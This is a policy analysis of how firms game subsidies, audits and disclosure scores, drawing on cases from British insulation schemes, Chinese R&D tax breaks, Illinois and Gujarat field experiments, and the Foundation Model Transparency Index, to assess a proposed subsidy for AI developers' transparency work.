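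The comparison also can't detect poor work that crews do every day of the week. Giraudet's review cites a broader estimate from 9,800 renovations in Illinois, where actual savings were 51 percent below the predictions. The researchers attributed 42 percent of this gap to poor work and 40 percent to errors in the engineering models. Poor work therefore reduced savings by about a fifth of the predicted amount. Christensen, Francisco and Myers (2025) also list underperforming contractors among the causes of missed savings, and performance bonuses are one possible remedy.

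### Certified installers in Britain

Governments often require certified installers for hidden work. Britain relied on them in two linked schemes, the fourth Energy Company Obligation and the Great British Insulation Scheme. The schemes made energy suppliers pay for home upgrades, mainly for people on low incomes, and the suppliers recovered the money through customers' bills. By March 2025 the schemes had upgraded 304,500 homes at a cost of £4.2 billion.

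On paper, there were many checks. An installer needed a certificate from a certification body accredited by a national organisation, and had to register with TrustMark, a government-endorsed quality scheme. An assessor measured the home's energy performance, and a coordinator reviewed the plan and the finished work.

The government's auditors later inspected a random sample of 758 homes with wall insulation. They found major defects in 98 percent of those with external insulation and 29 percent of those with internal insulation, according to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025). Across both schemes, that comes to between 32,000 and 35,000 homes. Many were at risk of damp and mould, and 6 percent of the homes with external insulation had problems, such as inadequate ventilation, that put people in immediate danger.

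The defects may not all have come from gaming, since officials and TrustMark also blamed poorly trained workers and confusion about which standards applied. The regulator, Ofgem, estimated separately that businesses had falsified claims for 5,600 to 16,500 homes. Those claims were worth £56 million to £165 million, or 1.3 to 3.9 percent of the schemes' cost. Bad wall insulation thus affected about two to six times as many homes as suspected false claims did.

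The amount of fraud is disputed. Ofgem later identified 1.75 percent of the schemes' value as fraudulent, just below the 2 percent that the energy department would tolerate. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found it "inconceivable" that fraud was no higher with so many defects, according to its report as published by IHBC, a building conservation institute. In January 2026 the committee recommended that the Serious Fraud Office investigate, according to The Construction Index's *MPs recommend Serious Fraud Office investigates insulation scandal* (2026). The National Audit Office concluded that the government's data were too poor for an accurate estimate.

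The certificates failed partly because coordinators often depended financially on the installers whose work they checked. The government had separated the two roles to make the checks independent, but installers often hired the coordinators, and some coordinators worked for the installer's company. A coordinator who rejected too much work could lose the installer's business. The amount an installer could charge an energy supplier also depended on the predicted savings, which gave everyone involved a reason to exaggerate them.

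Installers could also reduce their chances of an audit. Certification bodies had to inspect between 3 and 7 percent of each installer's external wall jobs, depending on earlier results. An installer could hold certificates from several bodies, or switch between them, so that each body had little record of the installer's past results and inspected at the lower rate. The certification bodies' records listed fewer installations than TrustMark's, possibly because installers had understated their work.

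At these rates, doing bad work and repairing whatever the inspectors found could be cheaper than doing good work. Suppose, for illustration, that insulating the outside of a home properly costs an installer £2,000 more than doing it badly, or £200,000 more across 100 homes. If inspectors visit three of those homes and find all three defective, the installer has to repair them. TrustMark expects most such repairs to cost between £5,000 and £18,000 each, so the three would probably cost £54,000 at most. The installer would be legally responsible for the other 97 homes too, but would pay to repair them only if somebody checked them and found defects.

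The certification bodies appeared to be carrying out the required number of inspections, but for a long time no one asked whether that number was enough to show that most of the work was sound. TrustMark received more than 30 forms for each project, but they provided no real insight because it didn't have all the tools to analyse them until late 2024, three years after it took over quality monitoring.

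Two other British schemes did much better with the same types of insulation. Auditors using comparable methods found major defects in 12 percent of external and 10 percent of internal wall insulation. In those schemes the government paid grants to councils and housing associations and appointed an agent to oversee the work. Closer oversight probably helped, but the workers may also have been better qualified.

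The energy department has since offered a free inspection to every household that got external wall insulation, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. Ministers also committed to a register of approved installers, according to Construction Enquirer's *Approved installer register to tackle home insulation scandal* (2026). Installers already had to be on TrustMark's register, so the new one will help only if it is harder to join or easier to be removed from.

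France has had a milder version of the problem. Its energy suppliers earn certificates for savings that engineers calculate in advance, and since 2014 only work by certified contractors has qualified. Giraudet cites a study in which homes achieved 49 percent of the predicted savings. Optimistic calculations may explain some of the shortfall, but certifying the contractors didn't guarantee the predicted savings.

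### Research that firms relabelled in China

The closest precedent for an AI research credit is China's InnoCom programme, which lowers a company's tax rate to 15 percent if it spends a large enough share of its revenue on research and development. The standard rate has been 25 percent since a reform in 2008. In the years after that reform, the threshold was 6 percent of revenue for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. A firm also had to sell high-tech products, employ enough graduates and go through a special audit.

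Just reaching the threshold could save a company a lot of tax. For example, if a hypothetical company with sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million reported another 1 million of research, it would reach 3 percent of sales and save about 10 million in tax.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines how firms responded, using tax records from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold for their size, and firms didn't bunch at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had their own tax breaks until the 2008 reform. They didn't bunch before the reform, but afterwards they bunched at 3 percent.

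Chinese accounting counts research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. Chen and colleagues used this to separate real research from relabelling. Hiring more researchers shouldn't make a firm's other administrative expenses suddenly fall, but relabelling office costs as research should reduce them by the amount moved. The researchers found a sharp drop in these other expenses at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

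Firms at the threshold may differ from others in ways that affect this comparison, so Chen and colleagues fitted a model of how large firms choose between doing research and relabelling. The model implies that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth. Firms with few promising research projects relabelled more, because real research gave them less for their money. An AI developer with a tiny interpretability team might be tempted to relabel for the same reason.

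Part of the drop could be legitimate, since a firm that wants a tax break may cut office costs or start recording its research more carefully. When Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was genuine, most of their other estimates barely changed.

The programme also increased real research, by 16.4 percent at the median firm that responded to it. The model implies that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by 9 percent. Whether the programme justified its cost depends on how much other firms learn from the research. Chen and colleagues calculate that it breaks even if, when all the firms that do research double it, each becomes a further 6.9 percent more productive by learning from the others. Other studies have put this benefit at around 20 percent, so a scheme can be worth having even if a quarter of the research it rewards is fictitious.

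Suppose an AI developer claims $40 million of safety research under a true 25 percent credit and relabels at the average Chinese rate. About $9.7 million of the claim is then ordinary spending, which receives $2.4 million of the $10 million credit. The government would be paying 33 cents for each dollar of real research instead of 25. At the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of relabelling, the waste would be about $430,000 and $4.2 million. Some of the real research would also have happened without the credit. Giraudet notes that typically half of the participants in home energy programmes would have invested anyway. The dollar figures aren't a forecast, since Chinese manufacturers faced different auditors and a different payment rule.

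### Why a threshold can beat a credit

Economists usually prefer an ordinary credit to a threshold, because a credit rewards every additional dollar of research, not only the dollars that get a firm over the line. Chen and colleagues also favor the credit if firms can't relabel. Their score compares the tax revenue a government loses with the real research it gains, and a lower score means cheaper research. The Chinese scheme scores about 2.5. A credit modelled on the American one, which pays 20 percent of spending above a baseline, scores about 0.15 if nobody relabels.

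With relabelling at the Chinese rate, the credit's score rises to 4.13, which makes it the more expensive option. The score worsens so much because the government pays the credit only on the increase in reported research, and relabelling can account for most of that increase. Suppose a company did $100 million of research last year and a credit persuades it to do $102 million this year. If 24.2 percent of what it reports is relabelled, it reports about $134.6 million. The government then pays the credit on an increase of $34.6 million, of which $2 million is real. In later years the inflated total might become the new baseline, which would limit the damage.

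The credit is cheaper than the threshold scheme when relabelling under the credit is less than about 14 percent of reported research. At higher rates the threshold scheme is cheaper, because fewer firms apply when the threshold is demanding, and the same auditors can examine each one more closely. This difference in auditing is an assumption in the comparison, since Chen and colleagues didn't observe an American-style credit in China.

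Raising the threshold also tends to select firms with better research prospects. In the simulations, a 6 percent threshold with a 17 percent tax rate would produce about as much additional research from large firms as the actual scheme, at a lower cost. But a larger tax cut leads to more relabelling. At the 6 percent threshold, lowering the tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

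A threshold is harder to justify for AI, because there are few enough leading developers to audit closely under either scheme. Requiring a fixed share of revenue would also be odd, because a fast-growing developer could fail while expanding its research, and a shrinking one could pass without hiring anyone.

### Which AI costs would be easiest to relabel

Chinese firms reported office costs as research because both were already in the same part of their accounts and only the firm knew which was which. Inventing purchases was much harder because China's value-added tax leaves a record of each transaction with the supplier. Types of AI transparency spending can be roughly ranked the same way, with those that only the developer can classify being easier to misreport than those that a supplier also records.

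Staff time would probably be the easiest cost to relabel as interpretability work. Debugging a model and studying how it works can require the same tools, and few outsiders could check whether a developer had recorded three days of interpretability work on a timesheet instead of one.

Developers could relabel computing costs as research nearly as easily, and much more money could be involved. Researchers often study a model by recording what happens inside it while it trains. The recording may add little to the cost of training, but a developer could charge part of the whole run to the research. If it charged a tenth of a hypothetical $50 million run, a 25 percent credit would pay it $1.25 million. Computer logs would show that the run took place and how long it lasted, but not why the developer needed it.

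Testing before release has a similar problem, because a developer has to find out whether its model works before selling it. The same set of questions can serve as a product test and a safety evaluation. Writing model cards overlaps with the work of lawyers and marketing staff, though it probably involves less money.

Payments to independent outsiders, such as a $2 million fee to an auditor or a grant to a university, would be the hardest for a developer to relabel, because the recipient has its own record of the money and can describe the work. But as the British coordinators showed, an invoice doesn't prove that the recipient is independent.

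Claims for free access given to outside researchers are only partly verifiable. The researchers can confirm that they used the model, but the developer sets its price. A developer could accurately report who used the model and how much, yet claim $1 million at list price for access that cost $200,000 to provide.

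## Field experiments on paying for measured results and on auditing

Most of the evidence from industry compares firms, such as Edison's two groups of contractors, that may have differed in more than their incentives. The study of European carmakers had no comparison group.

A randomized experiment avoids both problems. Researchers draw lots to decide who faces a new rule and who stays under the old one. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equally honest, skilled and busy, so the rule is the likely cause of any difference between them too large to be luck. The experiment shows only what the rule did to those people at that time. If the rule has several parts, the experiment may not show which mattered.

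An experiment in Illinois paid building contractors for a measured result, and one in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how pollution auditors got their work and their pay.

### A bonus for airtight homes

The federal Weatherization Assistance Program pays contractors to make the homes of low-income families cheaper to heat. Their work includes finding and sealing gaps that let warm air escape. A homeowner can't easily tell whether a crew missed some, so this is the sort of hidden work that went badly in Florida and Britain.

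A blower-door test measures the leaks. A technician mounts a large fan in an outside doorway and draws air out of the house until the pressure inside drops by 50 pascals. Outside air then comes in through every gap, and the fan has to keep removing it to hold the pressure steady. The reading is the number of cubic feet of air the fan moves per minute, so a leakier home has a higher reading. The average home in the trial started at 3,600 to 3,900. Homes with higher readings tend to use more gas.

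The Illinois programme tests each home before the work starts and uses the result to set a target for air sealing. Contractors normally earn nothing extra for beating the target. For *Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization*, Christensen and colleagues added a bonus for doing so during the 2018 and 2019 programme years. The work-order software randomly assigned each job a bonus of zero, 40 cents or one dollar for each unit of leakage removed beyond the target. At the one-dollar rate, a contractor who removed 1,400 units against a target of 1,200 earned an extra $200.

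An energy auditor measured the home before the software assigned the bonus, so nobody could pick out the homes where exaggerating the starting value would pay. European carmakers, by contrast, did exaggerate their starting values before their new limits.

| | No bonus | $0.40 per unit | $1.00 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 821 | 406 | 372 |
| Extra leakage removed per home | – | 66 units | 114 units |
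| Increase in gas savings | – | 22% | 25% |
| Average bonus per home | – | $114 | $283 |
| Value of the extra gas savings per home | – | $1,228 | $1,398 |

Contractors reduced the blower-door reading, which measures air leakage, by an average of 1,563 units on ordinary jobs and by 89 more, or about 6 percent, on jobs with a bonus. In gas bills from 1,216 homes, the savings from weatherization were 24 percent larger with a bonus. If contractors had gamed the test, the reading should have improved more than the bills, but the bills improved more. Christensen and colleagues suggest that contractors may also have supervised the insulation work more closely, and that insulation saves more energy than the blower-door reading reflects. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since the margin of error on the 24 percent runs from about 9 to 38 percent.

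Inspectors called contractors back to fix the air sealing on 7.8 percent of ordinary jobs and on roughly 5 percent of jobs with a bonus. This evidence is weaker, because a difference of that size would arise by chance almost one time in ten.

### Did the unpaid work suffer?

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one task can help or harm performance on others. Christensen and colleagues looked for harm in tasks that can't affect the blower-door reading, such as replacing a furnace. The estimated rate at which inspectors called contractors back for these tasks rose by 1.7 percentage points from a base of about 5 percent, which could easily be chance. However, the data can't rule out a rise of almost 5 points, which would nearly double the rate.

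The gas bills are some reassurance, because bad work on the furnace or the insulation would probably have reduced the savings, but they would not reveal a furnace with unsafe ventilation. Christensen and colleagues also checked whether contractors neglected jobs without a bonus while working on jobs with one, and found no meaningful effect.

The bonus's effects on leakage and gas use stayed about the same as contractors gained experience with it. If contractors had gradually found a way to improve the leakage reading without saving gas, the effect on leakage should have grown relative to the effect on gas use.

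Several features of the programme probably helped. The easiest way to get a better reading was to seal more leaks, which was the programme's aim. Contractors still had to meet minimum standards on every task, and a certified inspector checked the finished job and could make them return without extra pay. The average bonus was only 1 to 3 percent of the total cost of the job, so a contractor who neglected the furnace to earn it could easily have lost money.

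### Forty cents or a dollar

The higher rate cost two and a half times as much as the lower one but removed only slightly more leakage and saved only slightly more gas. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the best rate is about 40 cents and no higher.

Their argument for this seems to count the cost of the bonus twice. They write that the social benefit barely rises between the two rates, from $1,114 to $1,115 per home, while the cost of the bonus keeps rising, but they have already subtracted the bonus from both figures. Before that subtraction, the value of the saved gas and avoided emissions rises by $170, from $1,228 to $1,398, assuming a ton of carbon dioxide does $121 of damage. The average bonus rises by $169, so the extra spending roughly breaks even. Some of the extra bonus is also profit for the contractor, which is a cost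 to the programme but not to society as a whole.

A government with a fixed budget should still prefer the lower rate. Each dollar of bonus produces about $11 of benefits at $0.40 per unit and about $5 at $1 per unit, so the same money does more good if the programme spreads it over more homes.

By a rough calculation, more than three quarters of the bonus money rewarded work that contractors would have done anyway. At 40 cents per unit, the average bonus of $114 paid for 285 units beyond the target, but the bonus increased the amount removed by only about 66 units. The bonus was still worthwhile because the additional savings were worth much more than it cost.

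Contractors who had done the best work in the previous year responded most strongly to the bonus. They removed about 200 extra units, compared with about 60 for the others, although this difference is statistically weak. Unlike a minimum standard, a bonus gives good contractors a reason to do more where the extra work is cheap.

### Auditors whom the factory pays

Factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors, whereas contractors in Illinois didn't choose the inspectors who checked their work. In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have an audit every year. Most of the plants in the later trial had to hire and pay a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

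Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, the prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. An honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, or about $850 at the time. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees, and some auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

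Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly chose 233 of these for new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
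- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
- Engineering colleges carried out unannounced *back-checks*, in which they repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

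Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules. The results were especially bad for particulate matter (the dust and soot in boiler smoke), which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent did.

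The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor lying only to protect a client would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

In Gujarat, the second measurement showed that most of the bunching existed only in the reports. Bunching alone could not have proved this, because it can also be real. Manufacturers did design many refrigerators to sit exactly at the Energy Star threshold.

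### What honest audits changed

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. But auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired it directly, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

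Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that took part in the trial, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Its size is somewhat uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped such readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

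The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. A very dirty plant therefore risked much more from an accurate report than a plant slightly over the limit. This suggests that better information about AI developers would change their behaviour only if somebody was prepared to act on it.

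Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because the costs include pollution-control equipment but not the expense of running it.

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that linking pay to accuracy had an effect of its own. But this evidence isn't experimental, because the link was introduced for all the auditors under the new rules at the same time.

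More inspections of the usual kind achieved less. In a parallel experiment, retired board staff roughly doubled the number of government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspected plants received more citations, but their pollution didn't fall significantly, according to preliminary results that Duflo and colleagues reported to their funder. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction. They suggest that the extra inspections had little effect because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

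### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat adopted part of the tested system. The board's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, so they took effect only in January 2015. New software then assigned auditors at random, and the board set the auditors' fees in advance. The board still planned to use random assignment for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020).

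The board did not keep the back-checks. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the trial's funder, found that officials were still examining the auditors' reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. The review suggests that a lack of money or staff, or pressure from existing auditors, may have been the reason. Without back-checks, the board also had no independent readings to check an auditor's accuracy against.

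Later evidence about the audits is discouraging. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 of them from 2017 to 2019, many from large power stations, refineries and cement plants. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that only six of the audits calculated the plant's total emissions and that five of those got them wrong. Air readings in the audits also didn't match those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. The national auditor concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated", partly because the public couldn't see the reports.

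These plants were mostly larger than those in the trial, and a mismatch doesn't show which reading was false, so the findings don't prove that auditors went back to inventing numbers. But they do show that random assignment and fixed fees weren't enough to make the audits useful. There is also no later survey like the one at the end of the trial to show whether the fall in pollution lasted.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but changed nothing, 3ie reports. In August 2025, India issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules assign audits at random, according to a summary by TaxTMI, a tax and legal information service. But industries can also hire registered auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave auditors' payment to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution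 authorities* (2025). The rules do forbid auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit.

### How far the results apply to AI transparency

As with energy labels, both trials used a measure with a physical unit, and a second person could repeat the measurement cheaply. An air sample from a chimney typically takes 30 to 45 minutes to collect. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams per cubic metre and a college repeatedly finds 400, the auditor can be asked to explain the difference. But two experts who disagree about how well a developer understands its model may both be honest and competent, so an agency could hardly cut one expert's fee because the other gave a different score.

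Some parts of a transparency claim are easier to recheck. An independent AI evaluator could rerun a safety test, or compare a published list of incidents with the developer's internal records. Paying auditors for accuracy could therefore work for these parts, even if it can't work for a general judgment about insight.

In Illinois, gas bills from the utilities also showed whether the improvement being paid for achieved its purpose. A transparency subsidy has no equivalent record of whether outsiders understand a model better.

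The people under the new rules also had little influence over them. Illinois contractors could only accept the bonus or ignore it. The Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized, each with less than about $2 million in capital. Manufacturers sued to end the audits but lost in 2010, and the court told the board to make better use of the reports, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). Large AI developers are in a stronger position to influence their rules, more like the European carmakers in the dispute over plug-in hybrids. OpenAI has already backed one of the liability bills.

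The Gujarat trial also relied on penalties, not subsidies. Plants had to accept the auditor they were assigned, though roughly 30 percent submitted no report in a given year. A developer that doesn't want a strict auditor can decline a voluntary subsidy. If the payment is too small, the developers with the most to hide may be the first to decline.

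## How AI developers have responded to transparency scores and disclosure laws

Many AI developers have declined to take part in a voluntary transparency scheme. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run since 2023 by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The researchers asked developers to report on their own practices, and the share that agreed fell from 74 percent in 2024 (14 of 19) to 30 percent in 2025 (7 of 23), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy.

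Developers aren't paid for scoring well on the Index. A good score brings publicity and perhaps some business, since a few developers told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. If companies shape their disclosures to suit the score anyway, they would probably do so more if a tax credit depended on it.

### How the Index turns disclosures into points

The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the latest edition in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Thirty-four of its indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

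Either the company writes a report that addresses each indicator, or the researchers compile one from public sources. Two researchers then score every answer separately and settle their disagreements. The company sees the draft scores and can dispute them or add information before they are published. The researchers check whether a statement meets the wording of the indicator, but they can't inspect a company's internal records, so they often can't tell whether the statement is true.

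Every indicator counts the same, however much it reveals. In 2025, all 13 companies earned a point for publishing their terms of use, which they would want to do anyway for legal reasons. None earned the point for disclosing how much a model's training data overlapped with the questions used to test it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or reproduced it from its training data. A subsidy paid per point would reward both disclosures equally.

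The scoring was also generous at first. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) usually rounded half-points up and gave a point to a developer that explicitly said it did not share the information. It also names Goodhart's law as a risk. The 2025 edition is stricter. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but it must now list the abilities it deliberately trained for. It can still earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

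### Why the average rose and then fell

| Edition | Developers scored | Who wrote the reports | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), researchers (6) | 40.69 | 95 | 14 |

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

The indicators stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but companies began to write their own reports. On average, they gave new information on 16.6 indicators, which earned them 14.2 points, about two thirds of the 21-point rise. Some of this information was substantial. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity.

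Other new information took almost no effort to disclose. The largest share concerned the people who create and label training data, mostly because Microsoft, Mistral and the group behind the StarCoder model reported using no such labour from outside their own organizations. The published averages imply that each of the three received all seven points available for data labour for disclosing essentially one fact. Without these three developers, the average score on this topic falls from 50 to 36 percent.

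A company that uses no outside labour can earn seven points by saying so in one sentence, while a company that does use it has to describe wages, working conditions and instructions to earn the same seven. The one-sentence statements may well be true, and they are worth knowing, but the total overstates how much the public learned.

The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. It doesn't show that the industry became that much more secretive, because both the indicators and the group of companies scored had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and 9 were unchanged. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each.

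Some companies became more secretive, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. In 2024 OpenAI also publicly explained in fair detail how it enforced its usage rules. Human reviewers and automated systems looked for violations, and repeated violations could lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. In the corresponding document for its o3 model, OpenAI wrote only that the model could refuse to use its image tool if a request might break the rules. The o3 document gives outsiders very little to check, whereas the 2024 explanation let them ask how many users OpenAI had banned and whether the reviewers were catching the right ones.

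The average score of the six companies that appeared in all three editions rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, even though the indicators got harder. Over the same period, AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66, while Meta fell from 54 to 31.

### Openness or effort spent on the form

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition, up from 64 the year before. Part of the increase may come from skill at filling in the form. The researchers had started providing example answers, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of those examples.

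IBM's score of 95 reflects the substance of its disclosures as well as their formatting. IBM gave six pieces of information that no other company gave, including the sources of its licensed data. It put the cost of its model at $10 million and broke this down into data processing, experiments, the main training run and later refinement. It was also the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. IBM seems to have been willing to share a lot, and following the examples ensured that it got credit for everything it shared.

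IBM also had less to lose from disclosure than some of its competitors. It sells mainly to other businesses, which want reassurance about the models they build into their own products. The $10 million cost that IBM disclosed is also low for a model. Writer, the only other company to disclose a cost, reported $7 million to $8 million. The companies whose models used the most computing power, by outside estimates, were the least open about how much they used.

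Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. One reason is that companies can reveal things no outsider could find, such as an organization chart. But companies also chose whether to write a report, and the more open ones may have been more willing to write one.

Writing a report does not seem to be enough to earn a high score. Among the seven companies that wrote one, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, while Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI averaged 36.5. Anthropic, which left the first draft to the researchers but had its staff comment on it at length, scored 46, more than any of those four.

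Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that writing a report can't improve, because they require a company to release something publicly, such as the model itself. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these points on average, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned the same two points, so the groups differed only on the other four indicators, where they averaged 2.6 and 1.5. The companies that wrote reports therefore seem to have been more open to begin with, although four indicators and 13 companies are a very small sample.

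Companies also raised their scores by corresponding with the researchers. Between the draft and final scores, they gained an average of 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Some of the gains came from new information and some from clearer wording. An agency that paid subsidies by the point should expect similar negotiations.

The Index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, and all five ranked in the middle, with 31 to 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. They know of no evidence that the group coordinates its members' answers. The scores may be similar because the companies have similar secrets and face similar lawsuits. The low scores of xAI and Midjourney suggest that a company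 can largely ignore the Index if it doesn't mind the bad publicity.

The Index has also led to some disclosures that companies probably wouldn't have made otherwise. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time in response to the Index. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is rough.

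The Index seems to have drawn out real information, but mostly what was easy to disclose. None of the three editions shows a company inventing an answer. Total scores rose partly because companies learned what earned a point, and this would matter much more if each point were worth money.

### A duty that leading developers ignored for months

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. Copyright holders could use the summary to check whether a developer had respected their wishes, and privacy regulators could use it to look for sensitive data. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year.

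*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reports finding no training data summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Without a penalty, the richest companies did not comply even superficially. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but these fell far short of the template for these summaries.

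Blankvoort and colleagues, whose research Mozilla supported, graded the five summaries they did find. Four passed, and one of them, for the Swiss model Apertus, got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The same law and template applied to both, so a template doesn't guarantee a useful summary. An official who only checked whether a summary existed would have treated the two alike.

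Small research teams wrote summaries while some of the world's richest companies didn't, so cost can't be the main obstacle. But the teams that published good summaries mostly build open models and had already decided to be candid about their data. A company that expects a copyright lawsuit has a stronger reason to withhold those details.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The duties its AI Office now enforces include providing "sufficiently detailed" training-data summaries, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

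Three weeks later, on August 24, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of the most advanced models, which the law treats as a possible risk to society, had to answer additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, which he saw at first hand. The office now expects developers to have their documents ready.

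Fines of this size give every developer a strong reason to publish a summary, but they encourage a good one only if somebody checks the content. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The new complaint channels may help, because a data supplier or a former employee could know that a summary is wrong even when officials have no way to tell.

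### California's weaker version

A similar California law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover where the data came from, how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't assign enforcement to any agency or set a standard format. The state's attorney general could probably sue under a general law against unfair competition, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they can't collect the penalty.

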